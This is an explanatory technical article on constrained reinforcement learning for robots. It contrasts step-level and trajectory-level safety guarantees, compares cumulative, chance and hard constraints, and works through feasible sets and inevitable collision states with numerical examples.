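# Step-level and trajectory-level safety guarantees in constrained reinforcement learning for robots

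## Learned robot controllers and the two levels of guarantee

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a number rating the result, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that rated highly. Roboticists use it for movements that are hard to program by hand, such as turning an object between the fingers or flying a racing drone. Constrained reinforcement learning adds limits that the robot must obey as it moves, such as keeping its arm off the table and every joint within its range.

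One common way to impose a safety limit is to check or modify each command just before it reaches the motors, many times a second. This can guarantee something about the next instant. How much it guarantees about the whole motion depends on the robot, its surroundings and the form of the limit. The usual notation makes the step-level and trajectory-level guarantees easy to confuse.

### The learning problem

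An air hockey robot can supply the vocabulary. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, trained an industrial arm with seven joints to strike a puck into the opposite goal. The *state* $s$ describes the situation at one moment, here chiefly the positions and velocities of the joints and of the puck. The *action* $a$ is the command, here a desired velocity for each joint. Fifty times a second the program reads the state and issues an action, and each of these 20-millisecond cycles is one *control step*. (A faster controller, running at 1,000 cycles a second, turns the desired velocities into motor torques.)

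The *policy* $\pi$ is the learned rule that maps the state to an action. After each step the robot's program receives a *reward*. In the air hockey task, the arm earned reward for bringing its tool close to the puck, sending the puck forward at speed, and scoring. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one attempt, $\tau = [s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T]$. The learning algorithm searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards along the trajectory. A discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

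A learning robot finds better actions only if it sometimes tries actions other than those that have scored best so far. It usually does this through random sampling. For each joint, the policy outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, and the program draws the command from that distribution. Early in training, these commands are nearly arbitrary.

### Safety while the robot is still learning

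An arbitrary command that is harmless in a simulator, such as one that drives the arm through the table, may wreck a physical robot or hurt somebody. For many tasks, engineers therefore do all the exploring in simulation and put only the finished policy on the robot.

The air hockey results show why a guarantee that covers only the final policy may not be enough. The policy that Liu and colleagues trained in simulation scored on 87% of its attempts there but on only 12% at the real table, because the real arm tracked its commands less exactly and the real puck moved differently. They then continued training it at the real table for 3,000 attempts, about 24 hours, and the success rate rose to 71%. After the first 500 of those attempts, however, the policy tested worse than it had at the start. A guarantee about the final policy would not have covered any of this training, which took place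 on a physical robot.

Safety of the final policy and safety during training are separate requirements. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023), a survey of methods for constraints that must hold in every state, sorts the field by this difference. Some methods reach a safe policy at convergence, when further training no longer changes it much, but may pass through unsafe policies on the way. Others require every intermediate policy $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots, \pi_n$ to respect the constraint. Researchers call this stricter aim *safe exploration*. Liu and colleagues state that it requires every state on every trajectory produced by any of these policies to be safe.

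*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still describes this division. It states that learning-based methods guarantee safety only at convergence, and then only in probability. Control-engineering methods aim to guarantee safety at every timestep, but they need an accurate model of the robot or hand-made functions, and they may require extra computation and make exploration overly cautious.

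Safe exploration determines which policies the guarantee must cover, but not how far ahead the guarantee extends within a single motion. A mechanism can correct every command from the first training attempt and still not guarantee safety two seconds later.

### The constraint function and the constrained decision process

A constraint function $k(s)$ turns a safety rule into a number. The constraint holds when $k(s) \le 0$. Suppose a robot at position $q$ has to keep a distance of at least $\eta$ from an obstacle at position $z$. Then

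$$k(s) = \eta - \lVert q - z \rVert ,$$

which is negative while the robot is far enough away, zero at the permitted limit and positive when it has come too close. A real task needs several such functions. The air hockey arm has 21: fourteen for the upper and lower limits of its seven joints, two for the height of the tool above the table, three for the table's edges, and two that keep other parts of the arm from hitting the table.

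The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, the reward function, the discount factor and a distribution of starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so that the earlier history adds nothing. A *constrained Markov decision process* is the same object with a description of the constraints attached, which is how Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it. In the version that Liu and colleagues use, the attachment is a set of constraint functions $k_1, \dots, k_K$, and the learning problem becomes

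$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad k_i(s_t) \le 0 \ \text{ for all } t \text{ and all } i .$$

In much of the literature, a constrained Markov decision process has a cumulative constraint, which limits the expected total cost of a trajectory but may allow violations at single steps. Zhao and colleagues therefore use the term *state-wise* constrained Markov decision process when the constraint must hold at every step. Their example is a robot hand that may release a glass only over a stable surface, since a single drop could break the glass even if the average cost is low.

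### The statement of December 2021

*Robot Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Tateo and colleagues, 2021), from the Technical University of Darmstadt and Huawei's London laboratory, presents a safe exploration method called ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold). The method rewrites all constraints as equalities, which together describe a surface, and gives the policy only actions directed along that surface. Any learning algorithm can then explore freely among the remaining actions.

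Puze Liu, Davide Tateo, Haitham Bou-Ammar and Jan Peters explained their method, ATACOM, to a wider audience that December in a Robohub article, *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021). They write that ATACOM does not give safety guarantees in general, but that they can enforce "state constraints at each timestep". They name three kinds: fixed-obstacle avoidance, joint limits, and surface constraints, which hold a tool to a given surface, as when the air hockey arm keeps its mallet on the table.

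These three constraints depend only on quantities that the robot can command, its own joint positions and velocities, as the original method requires. The authors say they can extend ATACOM to constraints that involve other variables, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) did so for tasks that include working near people. But the authors do not promise safety over the whole trajectory for such constraints. In the Robohub article, they give the example of a prey animal that evades each predator in a group at every step but may still be driven into a corner from which it cannot escape. They conclude that ATACOM ensures safety "at a step level", while long-term safety requires reasoning about trajectories and more advanced techniques.

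Even the step-level guarantee has a tolerance, because the theory behind ATACOM assumes continuous motion while the controller acts in discrete steps. Some violation always remains, though its authors say a higher control frequency can make it arbitrarily small. Magliano and colleagues say their 2026 variant keeps the original guarantees provided that the model and the constraints are perfect.

### One formula and two guarantees

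A robot that satisfies the condition "$k(s_t) \le 0$ for all $t$" is safe throughout its motion, so a trajectory-level safety requirement on its behaviour would add nothing. The condition can be misread as weaker than this because it is written as one inequality per step. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Günster, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls it a stepwise constraint and describes it as focusing on safety at the current time step.

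A mechanism provides a *step-level guarantee* by checking or shaping the current action so that the constraint holds at this step or the next. A *trajectory-level guarantee* means that the constraint holds at every step from the start of the motion to its end. This requires either the mechanism or the engineer who designed it to account for how the current action affects the choices available later.

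Step-level checks keep the whole trajectory safe if, at every step $t$, at least one permitted action leads to a next state with $k(s_{t+1}) \le 0$ and the mechanism picks such an action. However, a check at time $t$ establishes only that the next state satisfies the constraint, not that a safe action will be available there. A robot can pass a hundred checks in a row, each of them correct, and arrive in a state where every available action violates the constraint.

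An engineer can rule this out in advance by choosing a constraint under which every permitted state has a safe continuation (the literature calls a state with such a continuation *feasible*). Checking each action against that constraint then gives a trajectory-level guarantee, even though the program running on the robot never predicts beyond the next step. Whether a method predicts the future while the robot moves is therefore not enough to determine which level of guarantee it gives.

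ATACOM's own safety theorem, which Liu and colleagues proved in 2024, has this structure. A robot that starts on the constraint surface remains on it at all later times if, throughout the region in question, some command within the motors' range solves the controller's equation. The trajectory-level guarantee depends entirely on this condition, which Liu and colleagues say can be met only by designing the constraints carefully. The theorem doesn't contradict the 2021 disclaimer, because it assumes that a safe command always exists, and the disclaimer warns that often nobody has shown this.

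### Two ways to run out of safe actions

A robot can satisfy a safety constraint at one step and still be unable to avoid violating it later, partly because a moving mass cannot stop instantly and motors have limits. Günster and colleagues use a standard test problem in which a cart on a short rail carries an upright pole. The pole must stay within 90 degrees of vertical, the cart must stay on the rail, and the force on the cart has a fixed maximum. A pole that leans at 80 degrees and is falling fast still satisfies the constraint, but the maximum force may be too weak to catch it, or the cart may not have enough rail left. Even for this simple system, they call it "very challenging" to design a constraint that secures long-term safety, and they attribute the difficulty to the limited force and rail length.

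ATACOM accounted for inertia from the beginning. In their 2021 conference paper, Liu and colleagues reduce the permitted speed towards a boundary as the robot gets closer, and they tighten the bounds on acceleration as a joint nears its top speed, both to prevent overshooting. The Robohub article gives variables outside the robot's control as a reason why step-level safety can fail, but not motor limits. By 2024, Liu and colleagues name both reasons. They note that the condition ensuring their equation has a solution is no longer sufficient once commands have a maximum size, and they describe constructing constraints that respect actuator limits as an open problem.

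The other cause is an uncontrolled state, a variable in the constraint that the robot cannot set directly, such as a person's position. Even a very agile robot can run out of safe actions when something else moves, and the moving object need not be hostile like the predators in the 2021 article. Liu and colleagues steered a simulated robot across a plane with ten obstacles, each travelling round a fixed circle at speeds up to the robot's own maximum. The controller knew every obstacle's exact velocity. The robot reached the target safely in 90% of 1,000 runs, and Liu and colleagues attribute the collisions to moments when it faced several constraints at once and no action could satisfy them all. They list as limitations that ATACOM covers "only single-step constraints" and that a robot may get trapped between moving objects.

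The distinction matters because the two causes call for different knowledge. If the surroundings stand still, whether the robot can always stop in time depends only on the robot, and an engineer with an accurate model can in principle work it out before the robot moves. If the constraint involves a person or another vehicle, the engineer also has to assume something about how they will move, at least a top speed, and the guarantee depends on that assumption. Günster and colleagues use "long-term safety" to mean both staying inside a safe set when the dynamics are known and the environment is static, and predicting danger when the environment moves and the dynamics are only partly known.

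## Constraints on every step, on totals and on probabilities

A constraint function sets a limit but does not specify how often, if ever, the robot may cross it. Researchers define this tolerance in the learning problem in three main ways, and a policy can satisfy one type of constraint while badly violating another.

Take an episode, meaning one attempt at the task, of $N$ control steps. A *hard constraint*, the kind in the learning problem set out earlier, allows no violation at all:

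$$\Pr\big(k(s_t) \le 0 \ \text{ for all } t\big) = 1 .$$

A *chance constraint* allows a small risk $\delta$ at each step:

$$\Pr\big(k(s_t) > 0\big) \le \delta \quad \text{for each } t .$$

A cumulative constraint limits the expected total. Let the cost $c_t$ be 1 if the robot violates the constraint at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $d$ be the budget for the episode:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} c_t\right] \le d .$$

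Many algorithms discount costs, as they do rewards, by multiplying $c_t$ by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation at step 500 counts for less than 1% of a violation at the start. The cost can also measure severity, such as how far the robot is inside a forbidden zone.

### Which requirement implies which

A policy that meets the hard constraint also meets the other two, whatever the values of $\delta$ and $d$. A policy that meets the chance constraint also meets a cumulative constraint with budget $d = N\delta$, because the expected value of $c_t$ is the probability of a violation at step $t$, and expected values add up whether or not the steps are independent. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) give the discounted version in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*: if the expected cost of every step is at most $w$, the expected discounted total is at most $w(1-\gamma^{N})/(1-\gamma)$.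 They add that the reverse does not hold in general.

A budget on the total also limits the risk at each step, but usually only weakly. The risk at any one step cannot exceed the expected total, so a budget of $d = 0.01$ keeps every step's risk at or below 1%. A budget of 1 or more places no limit on the risk at any single step.

When the budget is zero, the three requirements are equivalent. Costs are never negative, so their expected total can be zero only if violations have probability zero. This applies to several of the experiments below, which set the budget to zero.

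Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the budget is 25 violations. One policy violates the constraint at 25 steps in every episode. Another has no violations in 39 episodes out of 40 but violates the constraint at all 1,000 steps of the remaining one. Both policies meet the budget because their expected total is 25 violations per episode.

| Policy | Expected violations per episode | Highest risk at any one step | Chance of at least one violation in an episode |
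|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps, at random times | 25 | 2.5% | 100% |
| The same 25 steps every time | 25 | 100% | 100% |
| All 1,000 steps in one episode out of 40 | 25 | 2.5% | 2.5% |

A chance constraint of 2.5% per step would reject the policy that always fails at the same 25 steps, but it cannot distinguish between the other two. Whether that matters depends on the harm. A budget describes motor wear well because wear accumulates. A collision that injures somebody does its damage at the first violating step, so the last column is the relevant one for a constraint on collisions.

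### How small risks add up

At 50 control steps a second, the rate of the air hockey arm, one minute of motion contains 3,000 steps. If each step carries an independent violation risk of 0.001, the chance of at least one violation in that minute is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.95 .$$

A policy that is 99.9% safe at each step will thus probably violate the constraint within the minute.

Independence is a strong assumption here. A robot that is touching an obstacle now will probably still be touching it 20 milliseconds later, so violations cluster, which lowers the chance that a given minute contains any. With a risk of 0.001 at each step, the risk for a one-minute trajectory can be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. It is 0.1% if all 3,000 steps fail together in one minute out of a thousand, and 100% if every minute contains exactly three violations at random times.

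The union bound removes the need to know how violations cluster. It states that the chance of at least one violation is never more than the sum of the chances at the separate steps, however they depend on one another:

$$\Pr\big(\text{at least one violation}\big) \le \sum_{t} \Pr\big(k(s_t) > 0\big) \le N\delta .$$

A per-step risk of $\delta \le 0.01/3000$, or about 3.3 in a million, is enough to keep the risk for the minute to at most 1%. Assuming independence would raise this limit only to 3.35 in a million, so the assumption makes little difference when risks are small. For an hour of motion, the per-step limit is 60 times smaller.

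Risks this low also take a long time to confirm. A robot whose true risk is 1% per minute has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent one-minute trials without a violation. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that the risk is below 1% therefore needs roughly five hours of trials without a violation, and has to start again whenever the policy changes.

### Enforcing a total during learning

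Algorithms for cumulative constraints change the policy between batches of episodes to bring its average total cost within the budget. They do not inspect individual commands.

The standard example is CPO, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. Ideally, each update would pick the best policy among those that meet the budget. But that would require predicting accurately how an untried policy will behave from data collected with the old one, which, as *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) notes in its summary of the method, makes the update impractical. CPO therefore takes small steps and relies on approximations. It runs the current policy $\pi_k$, whose neural network has parameters $\theta_k$, and estimates from the results how expected reward and expected cost change with the parameters. These estimates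 are the gradients $g$ and $b$. With $J_C$ for the expected total cost, the update solves

$$\max_{\theta}\; g^{\top}(\theta - \theta_k) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) - d + b^{\top}(\theta - \theta_k) \le 0, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta, \pi_k) \le \beta .$$

The first condition is the cost budget, with a linear approximation in place of the true cost function. The second keeps the new policy close to the old one, within a *trust region* where the approximation is still fairly accurate. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently two policies distribute their actions, and $\beta$ is the largest difference allowed. If no policy in the trust region meets the budget, the algorithm makes a recovery update, which ignores reward and only lowers the cost.

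Achiam and colleagues prove that an exact version of this update improves the reward and satisfies the constraint. They claim that the practical algorithm satisfies it approximately. Yang, Rosca and colleagues (2020) handle the infeasible case differently in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*. They update the policy for reward and then project it back onto the set of policies that meet the constraint, so each update has a solution.

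Lagrangian methods turn the budget into a price. A multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much reward each unit of cost must outweigh, and training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and correcting the price:

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\, \min_{\theta}\; -J(\pi_\theta) + \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi_\theta) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi_\theta) - d)\big\} ,$$

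where $J$ is the expected reward and $\alpha$ a step size. With a budget of 25, a measured average of 40 and $\alpha = 0.01$, the multiplier rises by 0.15. It keeps rising until the average is down to 25, by which time it may be too high, and the policy becomes timid. The multiplier then falls, and the violations return. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the familiar oscillations of Lagrangian training to this lag.

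Both approaches permit violations during training beyond those the budget allows. The initial policy may be far over budget, and a recovery update brings it closer to the budget but not necessarily within it. The cost estimates come from a finite sample of episodes, so they can be wrong. Most importantly, the algorithm learns what is costly by incurring the cost. The multiplier, for example, rises only after the robot has exceeded the budget. Zhao and colleagues say it is impossible to guarantee hard safety at every step of training without prior knowledge of how the robot and its surroundings respond to commands.

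### Limiting the worst step

State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (SCPO) keeps CPO's machinery but replaces the total cost with the highest cost at any step of the episode. The machinery works on sums, and a maximum is not a sum. Zhao and colleagues get round this by adding a running record $M_t$ to the state, the highest cost so far, and charging the policy only when it sets a new record:

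$$D_t = \max\{c_t - M_t,\, 0\} .$$

If an episode's costs are 0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, the charges are 0, 0.2, 0, 0.3 and 0. These add up to 0.5, the highest cost in the episode. The constraint becomes $J_D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[\sum_t D_t] \le w$. The sum is not discounted, so a violation late in the episode counts in full.

When the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the highest cost in an episode is 1 if the robot violates the constraint at any step. The expected maximum then equals the probability of at least one violation, shown in the last column of the table above. SCPO's requirement therefore applies to the whole trajectory, even though its name refers to single states. With a limit of $w = 0.05$, the policy that violates the constraint in one episode out of 40 would meet the requirement, but those that violate it in every episode would not.

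The theoretical guarantee rests on a bound for the next policy $\pi'$:

$$J_D(\pi') \le J_D(\pi_k) + \mathbb{E}[A_D] + 2N\epsilon\sqrt{\beta/2} .$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[A_D]$ estimates the change in cost from the new policy's choices in the states the old policy visited. The last term adds a margin because the new policy will visit somewhat different states, and $\epsilon$ is the largest expected change at any state. If an update keeps the right-hand side below $w$, the new policy's expected maximum is also below $w$. On one task, the estimated bound was only about 0.001 above true values of 0.01 to 0.05, although approximation errors made the two overlap early in training.

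Zhao and colleagues tested SCPO in an extended version of Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach a goal without entering marked hazard zones or hitting pillars. They gave every constrained method a limit of zero and trained for 6 million steps, or 30 million for the legged robots. Some of the final costs per episode, averaged over two training runs, are listed below.

| Task | No constraint | Lagrangian | CPO | Projection-based CPO | SCPO |
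|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, 8 pillars | 3.48 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 6.63 | 0.26 |
| Drone, 8 hazards | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Four-legged robot, 8 hazards | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Two-legged robot, 8 hazards | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The cost for pillars is the number of steps in contact, and the cost for hazards is the depth of intrusion summed over the steps. SCPO had the lowest episode cost in 12 of the 14 tasks with tabulated results. Its reward was usually close to that of the other methods, though with eight pillars it was about 7% below the unconstrained policy's. In a further task with a simulated humanoid, SCPO had the lowest cost per step but a higher total cost than several other methods, because the robot took longer routes around the hazards and its episodes lasted longer.

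These figures are good evidence that SCPO comes closer to zero than the other methods. They are weaker evidence for Zhao and colleagues' explanation that the other methods fail because they limit cumulative cost. When the limit is zero, a policy that meets the limit on cumulative cost also meets the limit on cost at each step, and vice versa. The difference must therefore come from how well each algorithm approaches the same target, and with two runs per task, chance could have affected the results considerably.

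The results also show a gap between the theorem and the implementation. An exact update with $w = 0$ would produce a policy that never violates the constraint, yet every final cost in the table is above zero. Violations were far more common during training. In the eight-pillar task, the average cost over all of training was 0.0024 per step for SCPO and 0.0166 for CPO. Over 6 million steps, that is roughly 14,000 steps in contact with a pillar for SCPO and 100,000 for CPO. These contacts were simulated, so they did no damage. Zhao and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only in expectation, and they strongly recommend adding an explicit safety monitor for safety-critical uses.

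### From an average to a high probability

An expected maximum can be low while a few episodes go very wrong. Several members of the same group addressed this with a successor, ASCPO, which Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*. It limits the mean of the episode's highest cost plus a multiple of its variance:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) + \kappa\,\mathcal{V}(\pi) \le w .$$

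The link to probability is a classical result, Cantelli's inequality. It states that a random quantity with variance $\mathcal{V}$ exceeds its mean by $a$ or more with probability at most $\mathcal{V}/(\mathcal{V}+a^2)$, whatever the shape of its distribution. Setting $a = \kappa\mathcal{V}$ gives $1/(1+\kappa^2\mathcal{V})$. If $\mathcal{V}_{\min}$ is the smallest variance that any policy has, the highest cost therefore stays below $w$ with probability at least

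$$p = 1 - \frac{1}{\kappa^2\,\mathcal{V}_{\min} + 1} .$$

This is a trajectory-level guarantee with a stated failure rate, and it needs no model of the robot. But its generality makes it conservative. For $p = 0.99$, $\kappa^2\mathcal{V}_{\min}$ must be 99, so the mean has to lie about ten standard deviations below the limit. If the costs followed a normal distribution, 2.3 standard deviations would be enough. Oddly, the stated confidence also falls to zero in any task where some policy never violates the constraint, because that policy has no variance and $\mathcal{V}_{\min}$ is therefore zero.

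The risk still compounds, but over episodes instead of steps. If each episode independently has a 1% risk of a violation, the chance of completing 100 episodes without one is about 37%.

Zhao and colleagues depart from the theorem when they implement ASCPO. They replace two quantities in the variance bound with hand-tuned constants, and elsewhere they average over states where the proof needs a maximum, because the maxima were unstable to estimate. The probability in the theorem therefore does not apply to their implementation. They report that, in experiments on simulated locomotion tasks, ASCPO handles state-wise constraints significantly better than existing methods.

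### A multiplier for every state

Lagrangian methods have also moved towards constraining individual states. A single multiplier gives the constraint the same weight everywhere, so the policy tends to be too conservative in safe regions and too risky near hazards. A separate multiplier for every state would fix this, but a robot with continuous positions and velocities has infinitely many states. Feasible actor-critic, a method from 2021, therefore trained a neural network $\lambda(s)$ to output the multiplier for any given state.

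Zhang and colleagues argue that networks that assign a multiplier to each state oscillate even more than single multipliers. When an update raises the multiplier at a hazard, the network generalises and also raises it at nearby safe states. Once the policy learns to avoid the hazard, it collects little training data there, and the network can lose the high multiplier it had learned.

Their remedy, the augmented Lagrangian multiplier network, has two parts. Let $F(s)$ be the discounted number of future violations if the robot starts in $s$ and follows the current policy. (Learned values of this kind are a subject in themselves.) The first part is a penalty that grows with the square of $F(s)$ and takes effect at once, before the multiplier has caught up. The second replaces the usual adjustment of the network's weights. The algorithm computes what the multiplier at each sampled state ought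 to be,

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s) = \max\{\lambda(s) + \rho F(s),\, 0\} ,$$

and trains the network to reproduce those values. The factor $\rho$ also scales the penalty. It grows by 1% whenever the overall violation is too large, up to a fixed ceiling.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge and that the resulting policies are safe and optimal. The proof assumes that expected reward is a concave function of the policy and $F$ a convex one, which rules out local optima that are not global. It also assumes that the network can represent the multipliers exactly and that each round of training finds the best policy for the current multipliers. Deep reinforcement learning does not generally guarantee any of these conditions. The theorem also applies only to the policies that training converges to, so it does not cover violations during training.

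They compared the method with seven others on eight simulated tasks, training each for 4 million steps with five random seeds. The method had the best overall balance of reward and cost, and its learning curves were much steadier than those of the earlier multiplier network. When they kept the penalty but restored the usual weight adjustment, the oscillations grew again, which suggests that the regression step also helps to reduce them.

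In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues relaxed the strict condition $F(s) \le 0$ to $F(s) \le 0.1$ to avoid overly cautious policies. Their discount factor was 0.99, so a starting state passes this test even if the robot is certain to violate the constraint once, 230 steps later, because $0.99^{230}$ is just under 0.1. Training also samples states closer to the violation, where the test fails, so it still pushes the policy to avoid the violation.

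In maps of the learned multiplier for a robot passing obstacles, the values around each obstacle rise with the robot's speed, because a faster robot needs more room to brake. Inside an obstacle the values fall with speed, because a faster robot leaves sooner. The earlier network rated nearly the whole area as dangerous at high speed. However, the multiplier affects the robot only through training, and nothing checks the policy's commands during operation.

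## Why a safe state can lead to an unavoidable violation

Training can make violations rare, but a robot that must never violate a constraint also needs a *safety filter*, which checks its commands during operation. The filter passes proposed actions that meet its safety condition and replaces or adjusts the rest. The robot may still run out of safe actions, depending on the condition the filter enforces.

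Suppose a robot moves in a straight line towards a wall at $x = 1.0$ m. Its state is its position $x$ and its speed $v$ towards the wall, and its constraint function is $k(s) = x - 1$. The action is an acceleration $a$, which the motor limits to between $-2$ and $2$ m/s². Every 20 ms, the filter predicts the robot's position one step later and passes the command if that position is at most 1.0 m.

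Suppose the robot is at 0.9 m and moving at 1 m/s. It satisfies the constraint with 10 cm to spare. Braking as hard as it can, at $a_{\max} = 2$ m/s², it takes $v/a_{\max} = 0.5$ seconds to stop. Its average speed in that time is $v/2$, so it travels

$$\frac{v}{2}\cdot\frac{v}{a_{\max}} = \frac{v^2}{2a_{\max}} = 0.25 \text{ m},$$

which is 15 cm more than it has. Under full braking, its position after $t$ seconds is $0.9 + t - t^2$. The filter's predictions are as follows.

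| Command | Predicted time (s) | Predicted position (m) | Predicted speed (m/s) | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.920 | 0.96 | pass |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.938 | 0.92 | pass |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.956 | 0.88 | pass |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.974 | 0.84 | pass |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.990 | 0.80 | pass |
| 6 | 0.12 | 1.006 | 0.76 | fail |

The filter cannot replace the sixth command with a better one, because the robot is already braking as hard as it can. The robot hits the wall at 0.77 m/s.

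If the robot had been approaching at a steady 1 m/s, the last position from which it could have stopped was 0.75 m. The filter first rejects a command a quarter of a second after the robot passes that point. By then the filter has approved about a dozen commands, and its prediction was correct each time.

### Safe states and feasible states

The robot at 0.9 m is in a *safe* state because it satisfies the constraint now, but the state is not *feasible* because no permitted sequence of actions will satisfy it at every later step.

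For this robot, the feasible states can be worked out by hand. Let $p$ be the point where the robot would come to rest if it began full braking immediately:

$$p = x + \frac{v^2}{2a_{\max}} .$$

While the robot moves towards the wall, $p$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = v + \frac{v\,a}{a_{\max}} = v\left(1 + \frac{a}{a_{\max}}\right) \ge 0 ,$$

because $a$ is never below $-a_{\max}$. Full braking keeps $p$ where it is, and any gentler command moves it forward. Once $p$ lies beyond the wall, the robot therefore cannot come to rest in front of it. In the table above, $p$ is 1.15 m in every row. If $p$ is at most 1.0 m, full braking stops the robot in time, and it can then stand still indefinitely. A robot that is standing still or moving away only has to be on the right side of the wall. The feasible set is therefore

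$$\mathcal{S}_F = \left\{(x, v) : x \le 1 \ \text{ and } \ \left(v \le 0 \ \text{ or } \ x + \frac{v^2}{2a_{\max}} \le 1\right)\right\} .$$

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) derives the same result for a robot approaching a wall from the other side. The boundary is a parabola in a plot of speed against position.

The feasible share of the safe set falls sharply as the range of possible speeds widens. For positions in the last metre before the wall and speeds towards it of up to 1 m/s, 92% of the combinations are feasible, measured by area on the plot. The share falls to 67% for speeds of up to 2 m/s. For speeds of up to 10 m/s it is 13%, because above 2 m/s the robot needs more than the whole metre to stop.

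The shape of the surroundings can have an even greater effect. *The region of inevitable collision*, part of LaValle's textbook on motion planning (2020), gives the example of a small aeroplane flying into a cave with a network of corridors. Once inside, the plane may be unable to avoid a crash. In that case, no state in the cave is feasible, even though most of the cave is empty air, where the plane satisfies the constraint. States outside the cave are also infeasible if the plane can no longer avoid entering it.

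LaValle notes that the sets of safe and feasible states coincide for systems without drift, which stop moving as soon as the command is zero. If an engineer models a robot arm as reaching any commanded joint velocity instantly, the two sets will therefore be identical in the model when the obstacles are fixed. They still differ for the physical arm, which has mass and cannot stop instantly.

Feasibility also depends on the policy. Günster and colleagues define a state as feasible *under a given policy* if the constraint holds at all later steps when the robot follows that policy, which is a stricter condition than general feasibility. At 0.7 m and 1 m/s, the robot heading for the wall can stop at 0.95 m, so its state is feasible in the general sense. Under a policy that never brakes harder than 1 m/s², it needs half a metre to stop and hits the wall. If a policy has learned to brake badly,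 its feasible set is therefore smaller than the set of states from which the robot could stay safe.

### Inevitable collision states and the viability kernel

Researchers in motion planning describe the same boundary in terms of the states on its unsafe side. In the early 2000s, Fraichard and Asama's *Inevitable collision states* introduced the *inevitable collision state*, a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows. Whether a state qualifies depends on the dynamics of both the robot and the obstacles, which may be fixed or moving.

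Stated as formulas, the two ideas differ only in their quantifiers. If $s_0, s_1, \dots$ are the states that result from the actions $a_0, a_1, \dots$, then

$$\text{inevitable collision:} \quad \text{for every } a_0, a_1, \dots \ \text{ there is a } t \text{ with } k(s_t) > 0 ,$$

$$\text{feasible:} \quad \text{for some } a_0, a_1, \dots , \ \ k(s_t) \le 0 \text{ for all } t .$$

When the constraint is collision avoidance, every state is either feasible or an inevitable collision state, because the two definitions negate each other.

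One safe path is enough to prove that a state is feasible. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) applies this to aircraft. If one flyable path from a state avoids collision, that state is not an inevitable collision state. A fixed-wing plane cannot stop in the air, so the path has to continue indefinitely, but a circle that stays clear of the mountains is enough. Proving that a collision is inevitable, however, requires ruling out every possible sequence of actions. If a robot looks for an escape route and doesn't find one, its search may have missed a route that exists.

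In viability theory, a branch of mathematics, the *viability kernel* of a constraint is the set of all states from which a system can satisfy the constraint forever. Derajić notes that, under his assumptions, this kernel is the largest set of states in which a robot can remain safe, which is the feasible set. The constraint can be of any kind, so the idea applies to joint angles and motor speeds as well as collisions.

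None of these definitions requires the robot to be able to finish its task, so a robot that never moves again can still satisfy a trajectory-level safety guarantee. In LaValle's example, a car that cannot reverse has driven into a dead-end alley. The car is stuck, but a collision is not inevitable because the car can stop and stay there.

LaValle writes that there is no practical way to accurately determine which states lie in the region of inevitable collision, so sampling-based planners do not compute it. Numerical methods can now compute the feasible set for robots with few state variables, though Derajić says one solution can take seconds to minutes.

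### How checking one step can protect the whole trajectory

A filter doesn't need to know the entire feasible set. It can enforce any smaller set that the robot is always able to stay in. Let $f(s, a)$ be the state that follows when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. A set $\mathcal{S}$ is *control invariant* if

$$\text{for every } s \in \mathcal{S} \text{ there is a permitted action } a \text{ with } f(s, a) \in \mathcal{S} .$$

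*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control invariance from *forward invariance*, which concerns a system with a fixed policy. A set is forward invariant if the policy keeps every trajectory that starts in the set inside it. Control invariance requires only that, at each state in the set, some action exists that keeps the system inside it.

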